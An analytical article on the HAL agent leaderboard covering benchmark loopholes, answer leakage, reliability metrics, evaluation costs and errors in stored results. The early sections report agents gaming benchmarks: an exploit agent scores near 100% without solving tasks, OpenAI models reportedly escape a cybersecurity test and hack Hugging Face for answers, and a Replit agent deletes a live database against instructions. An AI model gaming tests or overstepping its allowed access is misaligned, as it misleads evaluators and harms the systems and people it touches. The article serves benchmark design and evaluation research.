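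The Berkeley team built an agent specifically to exploit weaknesses in benchmarks. According to Buntz, it scored 100% on six of them and about 98% on GAIA without solving any tasks. The best score on HAL's GAIA leaderboard is 74.5%. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) extended the audit to ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. These results show what a determined attacker could do, not that ordinary agents earned their scores this way.

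However, ordinary agents do sometimes go to great lengths to find answers. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes an agent that searched a public code repository for solutions the AI developer had removed from its test environments. *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, reports that OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face in search of the answers.

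### Protecting the answers

Benchmark developers can repair many of these weaknesses before anyone runs an agent. The Berkeley team turned past incidents into a checklist and built a system that repeatedly attacks a benchmark and patches the flaws it finds. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the system cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. The team fully patched two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, within three rounds. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers how to find and repair "unearned passes" as agents improve, since later models may be able to exploit a benchmark that today's models cannot.

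HAL's web benchmarks need internet access. The harness could block only Hugging Face, but that might cut off information an agent legitimately needs, and it would not have hidden the paper summary that GPT-4.1 found.

Publishing logs helps outsiders catch cheating. NIST gives the example of SWE-bench, whose public logs let other people measure the effect of a loophole after it was discovered. But published logs also leak answers, because the log of a successful attempt contains the question and a correct answer even if the answer key stays private. If a search engine indexes that log, a later agent can find it, just as Claude found the dog genome question in another project's dataset.

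HAL's encryption is a compromise between these two aims. It keeps out automated scrapers, but the decryption script is public, so it offers little protection against an agent that actively tries to find the answers. It also has no effect on copies that are already public, including the original questions and answers for GAIA and AssistantBench.

NIST suggests publishing logs for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest as a private test set. For HAL, this would protect the unpublished tasks better than encryption with a publicly available key. But outsiders could no longer check every result, and faults can easily go unnoticed even in an official file that anyone can read, as the TAU-bench leak did.

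## How reliability is measured over repeated runs

In 2026 the HAL team paused adding models to the leaderboard and turned to reliability, meaning how consistently, predictably and safely an agent performs, rather than its average accuracy. For example, two agents might each complete 80% of a company's refund requests. If one fails on the same kinds of request every time, the company can send those to its staff. If the other fails unpredictably, someone has to check every request. A single run of each agent would not reveal this difference.

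*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts with failures in real use. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change it. OpenAI's Operator was asked to find cheap eggs and bought some for $31.43 without asking for confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave ten journalists differing wrong answers to the same question. The paper's approach comes from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers assess how often a system fails separately from how severe the failure is.

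### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures separate what an agent can do from what it does dependably. For a single task, pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the probability of success in all *k*. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

If an agent has a 70% success rate, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, and its chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five drafts and keep the best, while pass^5 matters to an airline that lets an agent handle refunds unattended.

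A benchmark's average accuracy can't simply be put into these formulas, because tasks differ in difficulty. The correct pass^k for a benchmark is the average of each task's own *p*^*k*. In these invented cases the average accuracy is always 70%:

| Chance of success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 40% on the other half | 96.1% | 50.5% |
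| 100% on seven tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 70.0% | 70.0% |

For a given average, uneven difficulty raises pass^k and lowers pass@k. Real agents fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always solving some tasks while always failing the rest. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 67.7% on the 26 sound airline tasks, or 88 successes in 130 attempts. If the model had the same chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 99.6% and its pass^5 would be 14.2%, a gap of 85 points. But its five runs disagreed on only 12 tasks, so the actual gap is 46 points. The model must have solved at least eight tasks in every run to reach 88 successes, so its pass^5 is 31% or more.

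### The test

The final version of the paper covers 15 model configurations released between March 2024 and May 2026. Five are from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7), four are from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), and six are from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.2 in two configurations, with and without medium reasoning effort). The paper doesn't cover any of the newer models in ShellBench, such as GPT-6 Astra.

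Each model attempted GAIA's 165 public questions in HAL's generalist scaffold and the 26 sound airline tasks in a tool-calling scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. They also ran the tasks under three kinds of disturbance:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user.
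- The test software made some tool calls fail, for example with a timeout.
- It changed the format of dates and the names of data fields and tool settings.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the logs for rule violations and judged how serious they were.

Some published accuracies may come from three runs rather than five. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives that percentage. The published accuracies for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku also fit three runs and not five.

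The team repaired the GAIA test before publishing the final results. HAL's harness is supposed to keep answers outside the agent's environment, but Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for this work, describes a file containing the question and correct answer in a folder the agent could open. Folder names also revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went to online copies of the answers. The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked common online copies. It also fixed a missing import that had made agents fail every task with an `.xlsx` spreadsheet. HAL's older GAIA scores from this scaffold, including the leaderboard's top score of 74.5%, predate these repairs.

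### Twelve metrics and one total

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon distance between the action frequencies of two successful runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must be edited to turn one successful run into another |
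| Consistency | Resources | exp(−average ratio of standard deviation to mean), for cost, time, number of calls and similar quantities |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and accuracy, taken over bands of confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
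| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that had one |

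The Jensen–Shannon distance is zero when two runs use each kind of action in the same proportions. For the harm score, a violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

Princeton University's *Methodology* explains how the scores combine:

consistency = (outcome + average of the two action scores + resources) / 3

predictability = Brier score

robustness = (faults + environment + prompts) / 3

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

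safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

The overall score does not count calibration and discrimination separately because the Brier score already reflects both. It also excludes safety, because good scores elsewhere could otherwise hide a rare disaster.

The formula for outcome consistency has changed since the February 2026 preprint. The original overestimated the variance of pass-or-fail data, so any task on which the runs disagreed scored zero. Four readers reported the mistake. Under the corrected formula, a task solved in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one solved in three of five scores 0.04. In *New Paper*, their post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The dashboard's averages over both benchmarks now range from 0.55 to 0.87, but the two ranges are not comparable.

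The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but a few runs will often have the same outcome by chance. On average, it would score 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three, so the airline scores based on three runs are somewhat inflated.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it claims 70% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Suppose two agents each solve seven tasks out of ten:

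| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven successes | 70% | 60% |
| Confidence on the three failures | 70% | 20% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the three bad answers. Agent B's confidence is too low overall, but a user can catch every mistake by sending all answers with confidence below 50% to a colleague.

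The description of Princeton University's *Key Findings* page lists abstention among the things the dashboard measures, but none of the twelve metrics scores it. The closest is a risk-coverage score, which the team computes but leaves out of the total. It ranks tasks by the agent's confidence and measures how the error rate would fall if the agent answered only those it was surest of. The agents could not improve their scores by declining tasks, and they reported their confidence after finishing. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models could have raised their accuracy at least modestly by withholding their least confident answers. On the airline tasks, doing so would have helped most models no more than withholding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

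### What the scores show

Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model development improved accuracy greatly but reliability only slightly, with reliability rising moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Three models illustrate the pattern: Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024 (Princeton University, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), GPT-5.2 from December 2025 (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), and GPT-5.5 from April 2026.

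| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Airline, clean | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Airline, clean | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
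| Airline, clean | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. The predecessor is presumably the medium-effort version of GPT-5.2, since the version without reasoning scored lower than GPT-5.5.

**Consistency.** Claude 3 Haiku was more consistent on GAIA than GPT-5.5, which solved almost five times as many questions. The paper reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. A simpler explanation for Haiku is that it repeatedly failed the same tasks. Its results varied between runs on seven of the 26 airline tasks, and the scores imply that it failed another 16 to 18 every time.

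Agents mostly chose a similar mix of actions from run to run, scoring 0.77 to 0.90 on the dashboard, but they scored only 0.58 to 0.78 on order. Suppose one run checks the stock, charges the card and sends a receipt, and another charges the card first. The mix scores 1 because the actions are the same, but the order scores 0.33 because two of the three steps are out of place. If the agent crashed after one step, only the customer in the second run would have been charged. The two scores can also differ when an agent repeats the same cycle of actions twice as often in one run as in another, which lowers the order score but leaves the mix unchanged.

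Costs were harder to predict on GAIA than on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5's resource score was 0.84 on the airline tasks, which corresponds to typical variation of about 17% around the mean, and 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to about 49%.

Average robustness scores were 0.97 for faults, 0.95 for changes in the environment and 0.86 for reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handle broken tools well but struggle with rewording. The fault test may have been mild. According to the published pseudocode, the software interrupts 20% of calls, then makes up to three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error reaches the agent only if all three fail, which happens in about 2% of calls. The researchers acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the disturbances agents meet in practice.

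**Predictability.** Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination improved only on the airline tasks, not on GAIA. On the airline tasks, discrimination was 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, the same models scored 0.73, 0.80 and 0.76. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, had a discrimination score of 0.57, not far above the 0.50 expected by chance.

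Some of the progress in calibration may not come from models getting better at judging their own answers. The paper describes all the models as severely overconfident on the airline tasks. If they always erred toward overconfidence, the scores imply an average confidence of about 88% for Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. On that assumption, the newer models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose while their confidence barely changed. On GAIA, confidence did change, falling by the same calculation from about 75% for Haiku to 52% for GPT-5.2.

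Faulty answer keys also distort these scores, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 tasks and 0.81 on the clean ones.

**Safety.** The judge, GPT-4o, found violations in 50 of Haiku's 78 airline attempts and in five of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind across all models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but this is hard to reconcile with the dashboard, where GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 means an average severity of 0.6, above the 0.5 that the scale assigns to a medium violation. That average is rough because it covers only five cases, and it depends on GPT-4o's judgement, which the paper lists as a limitation.

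### How far the conclusion holds

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. They plan to add Claude Code and Codex. They also note that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

The choice of metrics matters more. Rabanser and colleagues say they took the dimensions from established engineering fields and fixed the list before running any experiments, which protects against picking metrics to suit the results. The weights are still a matter of judgement. If consistency counted for more than two thirds of the total, Claude 3 Haiku would rank above GPT-5.5 on GAIA despite answering only one question in eight correctly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) avoids a single average by plotting reliability against the number of repetitions,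 the strength of the disturbance and the rate of tool failures. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in four domains.

Rabanser and colleagues also say they designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically bring higher reliability. The Brier score doesn't meet that aim, because an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency, 0.31 for robustness and 0.92 for total reliability. More accurate agents were therefore almost always more reliable by this measure. "Lagging" refers to how small the difference in reliability was, at about 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy, but the two scales have no common unit. Individual scores, such as GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA, are stronger evidence that reliability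 is a separate problem from accuracy.

The two action scores compare only successful runs, so an agent scores lower if its actions vary between runs, even though the outcome is right each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variation can be useful, such as in brainstorming or when an agent has to get round an obstacle, and say that users can drop metrics that don't suit them. They think variation still matters when someone has to audit the agent's steps or when a run may be interrupted. Without the two action scores, GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA would be about 0.61, so the low figure does not depend on them.

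Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that agents will become reliable anyway as their accuracy rises. They agree that an agent that never failed would be reliable, but consider current agents far from that point. They estimate that for unattended, high-stakes work, accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before the nature of the remaining failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that.

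They are less sure about the pace. They expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, so they think it is wrong to extend the preprint's trend in a straight line, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The distance from a perfect score fell from 0.31 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.16 for GPT-5.5, roughly halving in two years, whereas each of those steps requires a tenfold reduction.

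## What it takes to keep the leaderboard current

When the HAL paper appeared in October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain the leaderboard for two more years, but they stopped adding models within seven months. They had intended to add harder benchmarks, test new models, build stronger scaffolds and search the logs of every run.

It is unclear exactly when the pause began. The last new model in *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, by Princeton's SAgE team, is Claude Opus 4.5, which the team first tested in late November 2025 and was still re-running in early December. The team's preprint on reliability came out in February 2026. The pause had begun by 29 April 2026, when the total was 26,597 rollouts, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The site still showed that total and the pause notice in mid-November.

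The pause may last. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) notes that the HAL team archived the harness's code repository in July 2026. Owners can reopen an archived repository, but they rarely archive one they expect to work on soon.

HELM, the Stanford project that preceded HAL, has slowed down too. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM's maintainers fix significant bugs when they have time and accept notable new models from contributors, but do not accept large new features. Companies can update their leaderboards faster. The Android Bench changelog shows that Google added eight models and retired six on 8 July 2026. But Google also makes Gemini, so Android Bench, unlike HAL, is not a third-party leaderboard.

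### The price of adding a model

A new model needs at least one run on each of the nine benchmarks. In the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, the average run cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench and just over $450 on Online Mind2Web. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the typical cost of running one agent on seven of the benchmarks at about $800.

A university could afford that, but the leading models, which readers most want to see, can cost far more. One run of o3 on GAIA cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the questions right. Running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would have cost an estimated $20,000, and even with that money, Anthropic's default spending limit would have spread the runs over four months.

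Some newer benchmarks cost even more to run. *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, an October 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, reports that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to test on ExploitBench. These figures don't include the cost of the engineers who set up and maintain the software.

Measuring reliability adds to the cost because every task needs several attempts. Hugging Face estimates that running HAL's whole evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000. The HAL team's reliability tests use only two benchmarks, but attempting each task five times still takes 955 rollouts per model, not counting the tests with disturbances. That is nearly as many as the 1,117 rollouts needed to run all nine of HAL's benchmarks once.

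### Getting a ranking for less

Two studies have used HAL's results to look for savings. Ndzomga, who also co-wrote the HAL paper, proposes testing new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since a task that every agent or no agent solves cannot help rank them. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. In the hardest test, which used agents from a scaffold excluded from task selection, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

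Some of that agreement is automatic, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. The method preserves rankings much better than scores, so a buyer who needs to know whether an agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time still needs the full benchmark. It fails altogether on SciCode, because only four problems fell within the range. The selection would also need to be updated regularly, because medium tasks become easy as models improve.

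Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked what more testing would buy. They analysed 29,923 HAL rollouts along with results from the Harbor Index, another collection of agent benchmarks. Their measure of a ranking's reliability runs from 0 to 1 and compares lasting differences between models with everything else that could change their order:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *S*/*s* + *T*/*t* + *R*/(*s* × *t*))

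*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *S* is the variance from some scaffolds suiting some models better than others, *T* is the equivalent for tasks, and *R* is the remaining variance, including chance. The numbers of scaffolds and tasks are *s* and *t*. Adding tasks shrinks the *T* and *R* terms but not *S*/*s*. If *M* and *S* were equal, a benchmark with one scaffold could never exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it had. A second scaffold would raise that limit to 0.67.

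In the real data, adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, and the cheapest designs cut projected costs by up to 83%. The estimates of *S* are rough because most HAL benchmarks have only two scaffolds in this data. Still, the direction of the results suggests that anyone restarting the leaderboard should probably pay for more scaffolds and fewer tasks per benchmark.

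Rankings of complete agents, each with its own scaffold, looked much better, at 0.935 or higher. These rankings include very weak agents as well as strong ones, so the high figures do not mean that HAL can separate two agents near the top.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A leaderboard also needs tasks that still measure agents' ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the source of HAL's 50 software tasks, was no longer useful. OpenAI's reasons, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (September 2026), were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so correcting for both would be difficult.

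The table shows the best score for each benchmark on the site of Kapoor and colleagues in November 2026.

| Benchmark | Best score | Model | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 38.8% | o3 | Answers are public |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 77.8% (95.5% with manual grading) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Declared solved |
| GAIA | 74.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answers are public; score predates repairs to the test |
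| Online Mind2Web | 42.3% | GPT-5 | Depends on live websites, which change |
| SciCode | 9.2% | o3, o4-mini Low | Very hard for 2025 models |
| ScienceAgentBench | 33.3% | o3 | Hard for 2025 models |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 72.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 High | Full benchmark has lost its value, according to OpenAI |
| TAU-bench Airline | 56.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini High | About half the tasks are faulty |
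| USACO | 69.1% | GPT-5 | Not solved by 2025 models |

All these models date from 2025, so the low scores on SciCode and ScienceAgentBench show that the tasks were hard then. A reader can't tell from HAL whether they still are.

Writing replacements is getting harder. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect says that evaluators first hired undergraduates to write questions, then PhD students, and now experts in each field, who are still sometimes slightly wrong.

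Repairing an old benchmark can make its new scores incomparable with its old ones. One release of τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, changed the success criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved attempts, 77 changed between pass and fail, which reversed the order of two models. A later correction to the benchmark's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to joint fifth. The benchmark's developers had announced that correction and published the results from before and after it, so readers could at least see what had changed.

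### Errors in the stored results

HAL's results also needed correcting after the pause. Liu decrypted the public logs, recalculated scores and costs without running any agents, and reported three errors to the team in September 2026.

HAL lists some runs at double their true cost. When one piece of software passes a model call to another, the logging tool can record the call twice, and HAL's cost calculation added up both records. Liu checked 134 runs and found that HAL reported exactly double the true cost for 70 and the correct cost for 46. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 High in the airline tool-calling scaffold is listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99. Because the error doesn't affect every run equally, it can change the shape of the frontier and makes some agents look worse than they should compared with others.

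Across the runs with usable data, the listed costs were 36.5% too high. Liu did not check GAIA or Online Mind2Web, so that figure can't be applied to HAL's total cost. Large cost differences should remain after the correction. Liu found no doubling in the SciCode runs without tools, so even if Opus 4.1 with tools cost only half the listed amount, it still cost about 180 times as much as o4-mini Low without tools.

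TAU-bench's grader runs only when the agent transfers the simulated customer to a person or the customer sends a stop signal. HAL's generalist scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before either happened. The grader ran in 98% of conversations with the tool-calling scaffold but only 51% with the generalist, and HAL recorded the ungraded conversations as failures.

Liu graded the missing conversations on the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database. The generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with the tool-calling scaffold. Most of the gain came from tasks where the database should stay unchanged, which an agent could pass by doing very little, though the benchmark gives every scaffold credit for this. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%.

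This result undermines some of HAL's comparisons. With o4-mini, the generalist scaffold's accuracy rose from 18% to 38%, compared with 41% for the tool-calling scaffold, so most of the apparent difference between the two came from the grader. The result also casts doubt on the largest drop in HAL's reasoning experiment, which was Opus 4.1's on the airline tasks, because both runs used the generalist scaffold. If the agent formally ended fewer conversations when it reasoned more, its score could have fallen without any change in the quality of its work. Liu pooled the two reasoning settings, so the published figures don't show whether this happened.

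Some of HAL's TAU-bench records list actions the agent never took. TAU-bench's grader checks an answer by carrying out the correct actions itself, and it adds them to the list that HAL stored as the agent's actions. Liu found such additions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record shows the complete correct solution. A developer who trained a model on these records would partly be training it on the benchmark's own solutions.

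The HAL team reproduced all three errors and added warnings to the site in early October. By 3 November it had not recalculated the costs or changed the scores. Copies of the data downloaded before October carry no warning. Liu's first report also contained a mistake. It missed 73 conversations that the grader had scored, and Liu published a correction in November. Checking old results costs little compared with running new agents, but somebody still has to do it and then verify the findings.

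### Who uses HAL's results

These errors matter more because other researchers have built on the data. Both Ndzomga and Hardy et al. relied on runs that the HAL team had paid for. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026), a system for automatically evaluating agents, uses HAL's logs and lists HAL's generalist agent among the agents studied. Hugging Face took most of its cost figures for agent benchmarks from HAL. Ndzomga added up HAL's published costs for 242 runs and got $46,000. Hugging Face describes this total as an independent reproduction of HAL's $40,000, but any doubled costs are in both totals.

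Hardy and colleagues may have a similar problem with the airline benchmark. If their data counts the generalist's ungraded conversations as failures, they would attribute part of the effect of a grading fault to the scaffold.

This record suggests that HAL's logs and results have been more useful to outsiders than its harness. Evaluators who want to run new agents can use Inspect or Harbor, which are still under active development. Few other projects have released complete logs for so many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and Liu could not have found the errors without HAL's logs.

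### Money, access and independence

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton programmes fund HAL. Kapoor and colleagues also thank OpenAI and Google for credits to test their models. There is no sign that the credits affected any scores, and anyone can check the logs, but the credits could still affect which models get tested. HAL's site mentions no credits from Anthropic, whose Opus 4.1 was the model the team could not afford to run on Online Mind2Web.

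*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) distinguishes contributing to an evaluation from having authority over its priorities, methods, publication and continuity. HAL's team chose its own methods and decided what to publish. Continuity was its weak point because the work depended on grants, credits and companies' spending limits.

The team tested models through the same interfaces that paying customers use, so it didn't need permission to publish, but it could only test models after their release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with privileges like those of employees, and test models before deployment. Evaluators inside a company may learn more but be less free to publish what they find. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that disputes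 over publishing findings had already begun.

Outside evaluators also see less of a model's reasoning than they once did because, according to Chen and colleagues, leading AI companies now release summaries of it instead of the original text. This makes log searches like HAL's less dependable. For example, if a summary had left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remark that it seemed to have found a benchmark question, a reader could not have told whether the agent had noticed. Chen and colleagues add that evaluators need to be able to work without fear of retaliation.

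### Sharing the work, or asking experts

Evaluators can help keep evaluations current by dividing the labour. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a final score that nobody else can build on. It recommends a common format called Every Eval Ever, with tools that convert logs from HELM, Inspect and other software. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) argues that shared tasks and tools also let evaluators spend their time applying expert knowledge and checking that scores mean what they seem to.

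If many groups contributed results, updates would not have to stop when one team ran out of money. But a common file format would not make their results comparable, because contributors may use different scaffolds, reasoning settings or versions of a hosted model. HAL's main attraction was that one team controlled these choices. Errors in shared software can also affect every contributor's results. Liu notes that the survey by Chen and colleagues cites HAL's standard cost reporting as an example of good shared infrastructure, but that reporting showed some costs at twice their actual amount.

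A different approach is to give agents long, open-ended tasks and have people judge the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents worked on two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. An automatic grader that checked only whether the code ran could have passed them.

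Unpublished questions also have no answers online for an agent to find, and an expert can recognise a good solution that nobody anticipated, which CORE-Bench's grader could not. But two questions are far too few to rank models, experts' time is expensive, and another expert might have accepted the work. A question also loses much of its value as a test once its answer is published. A company comparing a dozen models would still want something like HAL to narrow them down to one or two. It could then give those models a real project and ask its own specialists whether they would use the result.
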